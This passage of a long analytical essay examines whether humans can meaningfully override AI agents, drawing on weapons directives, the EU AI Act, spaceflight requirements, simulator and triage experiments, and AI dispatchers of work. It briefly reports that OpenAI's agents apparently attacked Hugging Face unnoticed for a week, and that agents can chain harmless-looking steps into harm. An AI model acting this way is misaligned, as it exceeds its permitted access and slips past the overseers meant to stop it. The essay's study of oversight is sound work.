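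The premise also gives organisations a reason to create "moral crumple zones" by giving controls to whoever is meant to take the blame. DiNapoli describes the collision of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, which killed ten sailors and injured 48. The Navy's first investigation attributed the collision to mistakes by the crew, who were easy to blame because they had the controls, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made such mistakes more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have suffered any consequences.

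### Whether an override is the last means of prevention

Engineers can add automatic protections that take effect after the human's chance to act, as well as before it. Oktenli proposes a mechanism outside the AI system that holds a high-stakes action for a limited time and aborts it unless a human has authorised it, so the action does not go ahead if the person is asleep or distracted. Sometimes the person needs correcting. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five specialists, who described situations in which a robot must guide a human or briefly take precedence, especially after an error or when time is short.

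Mavridou and colleagues nevertheless treat the human override as the final layer of control, for use when the automated safeguards have failed. This is a good reason to have an override but not to rely on it, because an action fast enough to get past an automatic safeguard in a fraction of a second will also get past a person.

Some systems lack this final layer. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 apparently had no antenna to communicate with an operator. If so, nobody could have called it back after launch. People who think an override is indispensable must either reject such machines or accept that the last chance to prevent harm is at launch.

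Oktenli holds that if a system finishes an action before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. This view confuses authority with control. A manager who lets an agent fill vacancies while she sleeps has authorised the assignments it makes, whether or not it was wise to do so.

### Three readings of "always"

DiNapoli rejects the argument's conclusion. He compares definitions of meaningful human control from four organisations: the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Center for a New American Security, Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross. All except the Center's require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli considers this requirement unreasonably narrow and at odds with what states do, since at least thirty already use defensive weapons with some autonomy. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can understand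 and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this while designing and testing, operating or supervising a system, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another.

The appeal to state practice is weak, because the fact that thirty states use such weapons does not show that they control them well. It may not even count against the requirement to intervene. A working paper by Scharre and Horowitz, which DiNapoli quotes, describes operators who may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagements but can shut the system down afterwards. Those operators have an override of a limited kind. Whether it is enough depends on what "always" means:

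- **At every moment.** Whatever the agent is doing, a person can interrupt it now. The ward manager could halt the rota agent at any second of the day or night.
- **For every decision, at some stage.** Each decision passes through at least one point at which a person can cancel or undo it. The manager could reverse any assignment before the shift begins, even if she could not interrupt the agent while it was working.
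- **For the agent's authority as a whole.** A person can always withdraw the agent's permission to act, although some of its decisions will by then be beyond recall.

An override button that works at every moment does not guarantee a chance to cancel every decision, because an agent can send a message in a few milliseconds, before anyone could press the button. It is also possible to give people a chance to cancel every decision without an override that works at every moment. For example, a bank could let customers cancel any transfer until midnight and then make the payments in a batch that nobody can interrupt.

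DiNapoli illustrates control over a system as a whole with a bag of popcorn in a microwave. The cook can't control any single kernel but can stop the oven when the popcorn starts to burn. Similarly, a person overseeing a swarm of drones may be unable to follow each one, but can correct the swarm when reports show that some drones have departed from her intentions. She has real control over the swarm, but her correction comes too late for anyone a drone has already wrongly killed. The power to withdraw an agent's authority is therefore enough only if each of its decisions does little harm, or harm that people can put right, as is the case with most assignments on a rota.

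The premises support giving a person the chance to cancel each decision that could do serious and lasting harm, at a stage when that person knows enough to judge it. They support the power to withdraw an agent's authority in a much wider range of cases, because an agent that has made one unforeseen mistake may well repeat it. They do not establish that a person must be able to interrupt an agent at every moment. If the manager can cancel each decision before it does any harm, the power to interrupt the agent in between adds little.

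### What the European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring and in medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

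Two of the listed abilities concern overrides. Overseers must be able, "in any particular situation", to decide against using the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output, which gives them an override for every decision. They must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, which comes close to letting them override it at any moment.

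However, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, and oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The maker of an automated ventilator could argue that an instant stop would endanger the patient and that a controlled handover to a nurse is the appropriate measure. The maker of a rota agent would struggle to find a similar reason to prevent managers from reversing an assignment. Article 14 therefore supports an override for every decision in most cases, and a stop at any moment when stopping is useful and safe, but it requires neither unconditionally.

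Article 14 also does not give anyone a personal right to override a machine. It imposes duties on providers, and Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each output. One exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

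These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it requires an override for only some autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Systems in the "operator-supervised" subclass must let operators step in and end an engagement before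 the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats this subclass as the closest match to a human on the loop.

It does set some requirements for all of them. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. In effect, these rules let people override the weapon's authority as a whole and set limits on it in advance.

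Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces start to use them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. For these weapons, supervision during operation replaces special approval beforehand, much as DiNapoli favours. This exchange is doubtful because the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles applies to attacks so fast or so numerous that an operator has very little time to supervise the weapon.

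Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive's central phrase recognises the value of human judgment, but criticises the department for carrying it over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The ambiguity matters because a commander's decision to launch a weapon might count as an appropriate level of judgment even if nobody could stop the weapon afterwards.

### Overrides in spaceflight

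A crew in space may depend on the same machine they want to stop. Mavridou and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including a NASA spaceflight standard. They describe the human as able to override or shut down the robot "at any time", which is the plainest form of the every-moment reading. Their sample requirement, from the American research organisation MITRE, obliges designers to let the operator override the automation and take partial or full manual control.

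Mavridou and colleagues add that an override must not inadvertently harm the crew or the vehicle. The NASA requirements they quote say that an operator must be able to change how an automated system is configured, but only within its safety and performance limits. If the system exceeds its safety threshold, it must protect itself, for instance by stopping or avoiding an obstacle, or request that the operator safely take control. In spaceflight, then, "at any time" has to mean whenever the change of control is safe.

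Only 11 of the 361 collected requirements concern overrides, as do 4 of another 448 that the researchers gathered from 19 further sources to check their classification. These counts do not prove neglect, because a single requirement can cover an entire system. But the second collection also contained only one requirement on recovering from failure and three on starting or restarting a system. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that specifications have a real gap in describing failures, restarts and handovers, which are when people are most likely to need an override.

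### What makes an override work

An override prevents harm only if someone uses it in time and it has the intended effect. That person must notice that something is wrong, understand the situation well enough to choose a remedy, have time to act, have the standing to do so, and not expect punishment for it. The system must also be able to stop safely. The override fails if any of these six conditions fails, so small weaknesses compound. If each condition holds in nine out of ten cases in which the previous ones hold, the override works in 0.9⁶ of all cases, or about 53 per cent.

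People have to notice a problem before they can override the agent causing it. OpenAI had every right to stop its own agents in July 2026, but that right was of no use until 20 July, when the company found that they had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about a week earlier, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). One reason people can miss such incidents, Oktenli explains, is that an agent may take hundreds of small steps that each look permissible but are harmful in sequence.

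Organisations do not always plan to monitor AI systems after deploying them. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet.

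Understanding the situation includes knowing who is in control. On the *John S. McCain*, steering had shifted by accident from one station on the bridge to another, and the crew did not realise which station had it. The ship was in a backup manual mode that let other stations take over the steering without anyone's agreement. While the crew tried to regain control, the ship turned into the tanker's path. Because several people could override one another, it was harder to work out who was steering.

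A person can have so little time that their decision is only a formality. The US Army's C-RAM system, for example, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli describes the human's part as pressing a button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile, and thinks even this is close to the limit of what people can do in the time.

A person's standing to override an agent depends partly on rank, which is why Article 26 of the AI Act mentions authority as well as competence. It also depends on what happens to them afterwards. A ward manager who must justify every change to the agent's rota in writing, but never has to justify accepting it, will soon make fewer changes. Many airlines deal with this problem through a "no-fault go-around" policy. They do not discipline pilots for the delay and extra fuel when they break off a landing because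 something seems wrong, even if the landing would have been safe.

Stopping safely can be difficult for software as well as for aircraft. Suppose the rota agent revises a week's shifts by cancelling the old assignments and then making new ones. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the ward has no staff. The agent needs a state it can safely return to, such as the last complete rota. The agent should also stay stopped. A standard for industrial robots, quoted by Mavridou and colleagues, allows a robot to resume autonomous operation after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

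### Feeling in control

The driver of a partly automated car can override it at any moment by turning the steering wheel. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers used this override and how much control they felt they had. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community in Delft. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove a simulated car along a country road with one lane in each direction. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and steered itself past slower traffic. Participants could turn the wheel but had no brake or accelerator.

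Each participant completed one manual run and eight automated runs of less than two minutes. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have caused a collision if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told participants that the automation was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

The automated runs used two ways of sharing the wheel, with four runs for each. Under "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation could both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver could continuously correct the car. Under "traded control", the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel with enough force to take full control. The automation began to take the steering back once the driver had eased off for more than a second. After each run, participants rated statements on a scale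 from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control and felt responsible.

Drivers could override the car at any moment in both modes, but under traded control they reacted much more slowly (by 1.33 standard deviations) and came closer to hitting the motorcycle. Traded control resembles the usual idea of an override, in which a person watches and steps in when necessary. The result suggests that an override works better when the person is already taking part in the task. However, the experiment used a basic version of traded control without warning sounds, so a better design might narrow the gap.

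George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with higher ratings for sufficient control, after allowing for the control mode and the other measurements (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014). They had expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control. Confident drivers may have become complacent, but this fits badly with the comparison between modes, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. Alternatively, a late reaction may require a larger movement of the wheel, which may feel more like control. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

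The surprising result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 predicted relationships between ratings and behaviour, each at the 5 per cent level, so one could easily appear significant by chance alone. The only prediction the data supported was that drivers would feel less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other (p = 0.001). But the car was following a recorded path with fixed settings and could not understand anyone, so drivers who felt understood were responding to how the wheel felt in their hands.

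George and colleagues present their results as preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another. They also warn that people may report feeling in control when their actual influence is limited. This is a problem for van der Waa and colleagues, who include the feeling of control among their conditions for meaningful human control. A hospital that wants to know whether its managers can override the rota agent will learn little from a questionnaire. It could instead test them, as in the simulator, by putting a few plainly bad assignments into a practice rota and recording how many the managers catch and how quickly.

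## AI systems that assign tasks or lead teams

The ward manager supervises the rota agent, but the nurses take instructions from it. If it assigns a nurse to Saturday night and she thinks this is a mistake, she cannot override the assignment herself. She can ask the manager to change the rota, or she can refuse to come in.

A nurse who refuses a shift assigned by an AI agent takes a greater risk than a manager who overrides the assignment, because the nurse may be disciplined for disobeying, while the manager is using a power that comes with her job. The manager sees the whole rota but knows little about each nurse's week, so she may not know that the nurse worked elsewhere the night before. The nurse, in turn, doesn't know who would have to replace her. She also remains answerable for her own conduct on the shift, even if the agent sends her to a ward whose equipment she has never used.

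An AI agent's authority over a nurse comes from the hospital, which may direct its staff only as their contracts and the law allow. If the nurse's contract excludes Sundays, an instruction from the agent to work on Sunday has no more force than the same instruction from a manager.

### Distributing, coordinating and directing

An AI system can lead people in several ways, and each calls for a different kind of override. A taxi app that offers each ride to one driver distributes work. It decides who does each job and leaves the driver to do it. Overriding one assignment is simple because giving the ride to another driver usually doesn't require changing the other rides.

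Software that plans an aircraft's stop at the gate coordinates the work of several teams. It assigns time slots for fuelling, baggage, cleaning and boarding, some of which cannot start until others finish. If the cleaners decide to come ten minutes later than planned, boarding also starts later, and the aircraft may miss its departure time. Anyone who overrides one step therefore needs a new plan for the rest.

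When a warehouse headset tells a worker which shelf to visit next and times every trip, it controls how she works from one minute to the next. She can physically ignore any instruction, but this is a real override only if she can do so without getting a mark on her record.

A hospital that uses an AI agent to distribute shifts could also let it plan the handovers between shifts, or message nurses during the night about which patient to see next. Permission for one of these uses does not include the others.

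### Who should be able to override a dispatcher

Suppose an ambulance service lets an AI agent send crews to emergency calls. At 5.40 in the morning it sends the harbour crew, whose twelve-hour shift ends at six, to an elderly man who has fallen at home. The driver has nodded off once at a red light and says she cannot drive safely. The agent sends the hill crew instead. Ten minutes later a woman on the hill calls with chest pain, and she waits 19 minutes for an ambulance that would otherwise have taken 8.

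The driver should have the final say on whether she drives, because only she knows how tired she is and she would be held responsible for a crash. But her refusal decides nothing else. She cannot see that the hill is about to lose its only ambulance, and she has no authority to choose who goes in her place.

The duty supervisor can see every crew and every call. He could ask the driver's colleague to drive, borrow a crew from the next county, or, if the man is warm and unhurt, let him wait. The supervisor should have final authority over who goes, but he can use it well only if he learns why the driver refused. If the agent marks the harbour crew as unavailable and moves to the next name, the supervisor may not realise there was a decision to make.

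The agent sent a tired crew because the service counts every crew as available until the last minute of its shift. Neither the driver nor the supervisor can change that rule at 5.40. The service's managers can change it, or revoke the agent's authority to dispatch crews in the last hour of their shift, but either step will only help on later nights.

The driver therefore needs a veto over her own part, the supervisor needs the power to replace an assignment, and the managers need the power to change the rule or withdraw the agent. A service that gives power to only one of them can still truthfully claim that "a human can override the dispatcher." If only the driver has power, she can refuse to drive, but nobody can send someone else to the hill. If only the supervisor has power, he can order her to drive even when she is exhausted.

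The driver was right to refuse, but her refusal gave the hill crew more work and left the woman with chest pain at greater risk. How much a refusal affects the rest of a team depends on what psychologists call task interdependence, the extent to which one member's results depend on what the others do. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a scheme with four types, in which members contribute separately, take turns in sequence, go back and forth in pairs, or all work together at once. When members contribute separately, a refusal leaves a gap, and when they work in sequence, it holds up the next person. A service that gives people a right to refuse also needs spare capacity, or colleagues will have to take on the extra work and may put pressure on those who use the right.

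### How often agents lead in experiments

Researchers have seldom studied AI systems in charge of people. Hughes and Habli classified 54 experiments on human-AI teams, from 53 papers dated before April 2025. They distinguished managing (directing or overseeing others' work with authority over them) from advising, which carries no such authority.

| Role | Studies in which humans had it | Studies in which AI had it |
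|---|---|---|
| Managing others | 20 | 2 |
| Advising others | 4 | 32 |

In 34 of the studies, one person worked with one AI, so these studies cannot show what happens when someone refuses work and a colleague takes it on. Unlike the ambulance crews, none of the teams had a manager outside the team, and unlike most taxi drivers on an app, their members did not contribute separately. The experiments therefore largely leave out the arrangements in which software already assigns work to many people.

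The count probably understates how often researchers have let a machine lead. Hughes and Habli included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, which leaves out much research on "human-agent" and "human-robot" teams. One of the two authors did all the coding, so nobody checked how consistent the categories were. But even if the count were several times higher, AI would still have managed people far less often than it advised them.

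### Two triage experiments

Two Dutch studies with overlapping research teams compared ways of dividing decisions between a person and an agent. In the first, van der Waa and colleagues interviewed seven health professionals, six of whom had tried every arrangement. The second, *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), tested 21 people without medical training and tried to measure how much control they had.

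Participants in both studies played a doctor in an emergency unit during a pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and patients got worse while they waited. The second study had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. Everyone worked alone first, and then the researchers tested three designs for working with an agent.

| Design | Who allocated the cases | Who chose the treatment | What the human could override during the session |
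|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | No division; the human kept every patient | The human, with statistics and a recommendation from the agent | Every recommendation |
| Divided work | 2021: the agent proposed a division. 2025: the human assigned some patients to the agent, which passed back close cases | Each for their own patients | The division |
| Advance instruction | No division; the agent took every patient | The agent, using values the human had stated beforehand | Nothing |

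Under the last two designs, the agent used a score for each patient. In the 2025 version, a patient got one point for mild symptoms, two for moderate and three for severe. The agent added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, sex, family situation and profession, based partly on the participant's answers about who should have priority. A total of three or more meant intensive care, and a total of at least two but less than three meant the ward.

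In the researchers' example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness gets a score of 1.2 and goes home. A married, 62-year-old nurse with the same symptoms and fitness gets a score of 2.6 and is given a bed. The participant made decisions only about kinds of people, not about these two patients.

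If two patients in the 2021 study had the same score and only one bed was left, the agent that shared the work passed both patients to the human. The agent working from advance instructions gave the bed to the first patient, even though the patients' order was not among the values it had asked about.

#### What the professionals reported

Most of the seven professionals liked the advice design best because they felt in full control. They had final authority over every patient, yet many of them took a recommendation that differed from their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten people who were not experts, but the professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors in general would do. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

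When the agent divided the work, the professionals valued being able to overrule the division. But five found it hard to keep an overview, and three stressed that watching the agent as well as their own patients put them under so much pressure that they could not exercise adequate control. The agent's decisions also affected theirs, because they could not use the intensive care beds it had filled. Some reallocated patients less than they could have. Two left patients with the agent without reading its explanations because reading them took too long, and one left patients with it so that they would get care sooner. On a five-point scale, the professionals rated how responsible they felt for the patients at an average of 4.58 when the agent gave advice and 4.16 when it divided the work.

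All seven participants were uncomfortable when the agent decided alone, and they particularly objected to being unable to overrule it. Six ranked this design last, and the seventh would have chosen it only with an override added. They had stated their values beforehand, and some noticed that the agent followed those values, but none felt that this gave them control. This counts against van der Waa and colleagues' view that people can keep meaningful control by instructing agents in advance, since the researchers treat feeling in control as one condition of meaningful control.

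The study had seven participants, so its results suggest problems to look for but cannot establish how common they are. Everyone tried the designs in the same order, so tiredness may have worsened their opinions of the last one. Technical problems prevented one participant from trying the divided-work design, yet the paper counts seven opinions of it. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many participants favoured the advice design: three, five and all seven.

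#### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues varied the order of the three designs and measured control in three ways. Subjective control was how much control participants felt they had. They rated statements about time pressure, their overview of the patients and the quality of their decisions, and later said how content they were with four of the decisions. Normative control was the share of decisions that an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged to follow the triage guidelines. Moral control was how far decisions matched the participant's own values, scored from −1 (against them) to +1 (in line with them).

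Ratings of subjective control did not differ reliably between working alone and the three designs. The test statistic was 6.17, below the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Contentment averaged 3.1 and did not differ reliably either. The paper's summary nevertheless reports that participants could exercise more control with advice or divided work. Participants felt less moral burden when the agent decided alone than in any other condition, but they also found that arrangement less believable and liked it less.

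The clearest differences were in normative control. Overall, 54 per cent of decisions followed the guidelines. Compliance was highest when the human and the agent divided the work, followed by when the agent advised the human. Both arrangements led to higher compliance than the agent alone or the human alone (p < 0.05 for each comparison). Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams comply best when the human has the final word, directly or through the division of work.

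But participants working alone made the final decision for every patient, and they had the lowest compliance, though not reliably lower than the agent's. The results better fit the conclusion that people and agents followed the guidelines more closely together than either did alone. The comparison with people alone is still uncertain, because all participants worked alone first, when they had the least practice.

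Compliance is also a doubtful measure of control. The researchers point out that an agent can follow guidelines without anyone controlling it. A participant can also break them on purpose. Some seem to have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for a sicker patient. This would count as a violation, because the nurse who set the standard judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free.

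Average scores on the measure of moral control ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and overall did not differ from zero. When the agent worked from advance instructions, it applied each participant's stated values to every patient. A working measure should therefore have given a clearly positive score, unless most participants had no preferences, but the score was −0.14. The researchers attribute this to how they asked about participants' values, since a few yes-or-no questions about age or marriage may not reveal what somebody would do with a real patient and only one bed.

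Neither study reports how often participants changed the division of patients. The professionals valued being able to change it. In the second study, dividing the work led to good decisions among students and others, but nobody has shown that this happened because they used their power to change the division. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same agent and the same division, and letting only one group change it.

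### Dividing work fairly

In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that only gave out work, whereas the triage agents also kept some for themselves. In the study's virtual bakery, a simulated robot assigned biscuits to two decorators in 30-second rounds. Lettered biscuits were easy because people could drag whole letters into place, but biscuits made of small squares were slow to decorate. Each participant met a second person and believed they were working together, but the on-screen teammate was a program.

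Six participants first worked with an "efficient" robot, which gave each task to whoever was faster at it, and then with a "fair" one. The researchers defined fairness as equality, so the fair robot tried to equalize how much each decorator contributed, given their skill, and how much work each got that they liked. By its formula, the result was almost perfectly fair, corresponding to seven on a seven-point scale, but the participants gave it 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the efficient robot. The team also decorated fewer biscuits with the fair robot, averaging 19.23 instead of 24.55.

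The formula gave skilled people less of the work they were good at, so that their contribution would not exceed their teammate's. Supervisors judging from outside had found this kind of equality fair in earlier research, but the people whose work was divided this way did not. A manager who reviews an agent's allocations may therefore see nothing to correct in a division that the workers resent.

Chang and colleagues then replaced equality with equity, an idea from the psychologist J. Stacy Adams. On this view, a division is fair when each person gets the same return for what they put in:

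(preference for each task × rounds spent on it, added up) ÷ (total skill)

In the second experiment, participants had an average skill of 0.85 for letters and 0.24 for squares, a total of 1.09, but their liking was 0.07 for letters and 0.90 for squares. Someone with these scores who spent all eight rounds on letters would get a return of 8 × 0.07 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.5. With four rounds on each task, the return would be about 3.6. The new robot aimed to bring the two decorators' returns closer together, but it gave this goal a weight of only 30 per cent and efficiency 70 per cent.

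Seven people tried it, again after working with the efficient robot. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Efficient robot | Robot balancing efficiency and equity |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuits decorated by the team | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Participant's rounds on the task they did best | 8.00 | 4.43 |
| Teammate's rounds on the task it did best | 0.00 | 3.57 |
| Participant's rounds on the task they preferred | 0.00 | 3.57 |
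| Fairness towards preferences (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Overall fairness (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Participants noticed that the second robot took more account of what they liked, but this hardly changed their overall verdict. When Chang and colleagues asked four of them which robot they would choose next time, two chose each. The researchers ran no statistical tests because there were so few participants. The efficient robot always came first, so practice or boredom may have affected the comparison. All seven participants were also the more skilled member of their team. The other decorator, which never got to do its best task under the efficient robot, was a program, so the study did not test how a person in that position would react.

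The experiment shows that people settle much of an allocation before any work begins. Someone decided that fairness meant equity, that a skilled person deserves more enjoyable work, and that efficiency should count for 70 per cent. A decorator who swapped one round of letters for squares would change none of these choices. To challenge them, she would need access to whoever chose the formula, just as the ambulance driver would need access to whoever decided that crews remain available until the last minute.

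### How much leadership people would grant

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about AI agents in everyday life and at work. Each participant considered nine of 45 tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. They rated how much of each task an agent should do and how much the agent should lead if they did the task together.

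People who wanted an agent to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task, even after the researchers controlled for trust, expected savings and other factors. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health and professional ones.

In their own words, respondents often described what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the agent carries out much of the task while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. Requests for help or collaboration appeared in 66.2 per cent of the usable answers and requests for the agent to act by itself in 48.0 per cent, with many answers containing both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly reserved review, approval or final authority for the human, but some of the other respondents may have taken their own final say for granted, because the question was how the agent should do the task. The question went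 only to people who wanted at least a little automation, and everyone in the survey had used AI before.

The survey also concerns a milder form of leadership than a dispatcher's. An agent that leads in planning someone's holiday works for that person, who can ignore its plan or stop using it, whereas a courier cannot dismiss the agent that assigns deliveries. People who would let an agent choose their flights may still object to one that sets their work shifts.

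### What European law gives the person instructed

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to allocate tasks at work based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics. A robot that assigns work by each person's speed and preferences, like the one in the bakery, would fall under this description if an employer used it. An agent that always sends the nearest free van probably would not, because distance is not a personal trait. Ambulance dispatch falls under a separate entry, which covers systems that dispatch emergency services, set priorities among calls or triage emergency patients.

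The EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It gives the power to override the system to overseers whom the employer appoints, not to the nurse or driver who receives its instructions. These rules have been postponed until December 2027.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives more protection to people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers, and much of it also covers the self-employed. Member states must write its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Until a state does so, and to some extent afterwards, a courier's rights depend on the country where she works.

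Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this job, which addresses one common reason people do not use an override. Platforms and workers' representatives must together evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must act, where appropriate by changing the system or ceasing to use it. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

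Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of an automated decision and to discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. They can also ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision breached their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

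Together, these articles give overrides to the platform's staff and a right of appeal to the worker. This works reasonably well for a closed account, which the platform can reopen. It is little use to a courier whose next order would send her up an icy hill, because she needs an answer before she sets off. Article 10 protects an overseer from discipline for cancelling the order, but it does not protect the courier if she declines it. Neither article covers what happens when the order then goes to a colleague.

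A rule that a human must decide leaves open how much that human has to do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question on 4 April 2023, in a case that drivers from Britain and Portugal brought against Uber. The company had closed their accounts because its systems indicated fraud. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and entitles people to information about the logic behind such decisions. Uber argued that its decisions were not solely automated because members of a specialist team had looked at the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

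The appeal judges found that human involvement in Uber's dismissals of these drivers was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome, or what qualified them to judge such cases, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions. In a related judgment on the same day, it required the company to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides.

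Under the ruling, human involvement depends on what the reviewer contributes to the decision, so signing it is not enough. European data protection authorities had already advised that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Talking to the driver can supply data that the system lacks. A detour that looks like fraud in the location records may have been caused by a closed road, just as a crew that looks available on the dispatcher's screen may have a driver who can barely stay awake.

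## Whether clear role descriptions are enough

The tired ambulance driver, her supervisor and the service's managers each need a different power over the agent that dispatches the crews. The service can give them these powers by writing down, before anyone starts work, what each person and the agent may decide. It is tempting to expect more from such a role description than an end to confusion. If people have settled the agent's role clearly enough, perhaps nobody needs to stand ready to override it. In full, the argument has five steps:

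1. People lose control of a team when nobody knows who decides what.
2. A role description fixes who decides, within which limits, and who answers for the result.
3. People wrote the description, and the people it names accepted it.
4. An agent that acts within its role is therefore doing what people decided it should do.
5. So the agent is under human control even when nobody intervenes.

It is hard to find an author who defends all five steps, so this argument is pieced together from more cautious statements. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues call a proper division of tasks the key to meaningful human control in a team, provided the division can change with the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want roles and authority to match what each member can do, but their third property also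 includes a way to overrule the agent.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, recommend "partitioning" roles, which means giving each decision to whichever party is better suited to it. In their bank example, the AI scores the risk of each loan, while human officers decide the borderline cases and tell applicants the outcome. Partitioning makes it easier to trace which parts of a decision came from the AI. But Gonzalez and colleagues also want humans to keep authority at critical points, with agreed procedures for handling disagreement, so they stop short of step 5.

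Companies that sell AI agents give similar advice for practical reasons. *What a strong team looks like*, a training page from the AI developer Anthropic, recommends a defined role for every human and agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells customers to write a job description for each agent, including how it should handle requests outside its scope.

The confusion in step 1 is a real problem. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that people usually specify the result they want from an agent much more explicitly than the authority it has in pursuing that result. Someone who asks a personal assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. Connecting several agents through a shared protocol does not by itself settle who is responsible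 for each part of the work, or what happens to the plan if one agent cannot do its part.

But step 1 shows only that people need clear roles to have control, whereas step 5 requires clear roles to be enough. A prisoner usually knows exactly who decides what and still has no control over the prison. The argument therefore depends on step 4, and on whether an agent that keeps to its role does what people decided.

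### A role description for a flood

Suppose a county rescue service has twelve boat crews and lets an AI agent dispatch them during floods. A duty officer works in the control room, each crew has a leader, and the head of operations decides which tools the service uses. The service could adopt this description of the agent's role:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decisions it may take | Which free crew goes to which call, and in what order. People in rising water with no way to climb higher come first, then medical emergencies, then everyone else. |
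| People it may instruct | The leaders of the twelve boat crews. It may ask the police, or volunteers with boats, for help but may not instruct them. |
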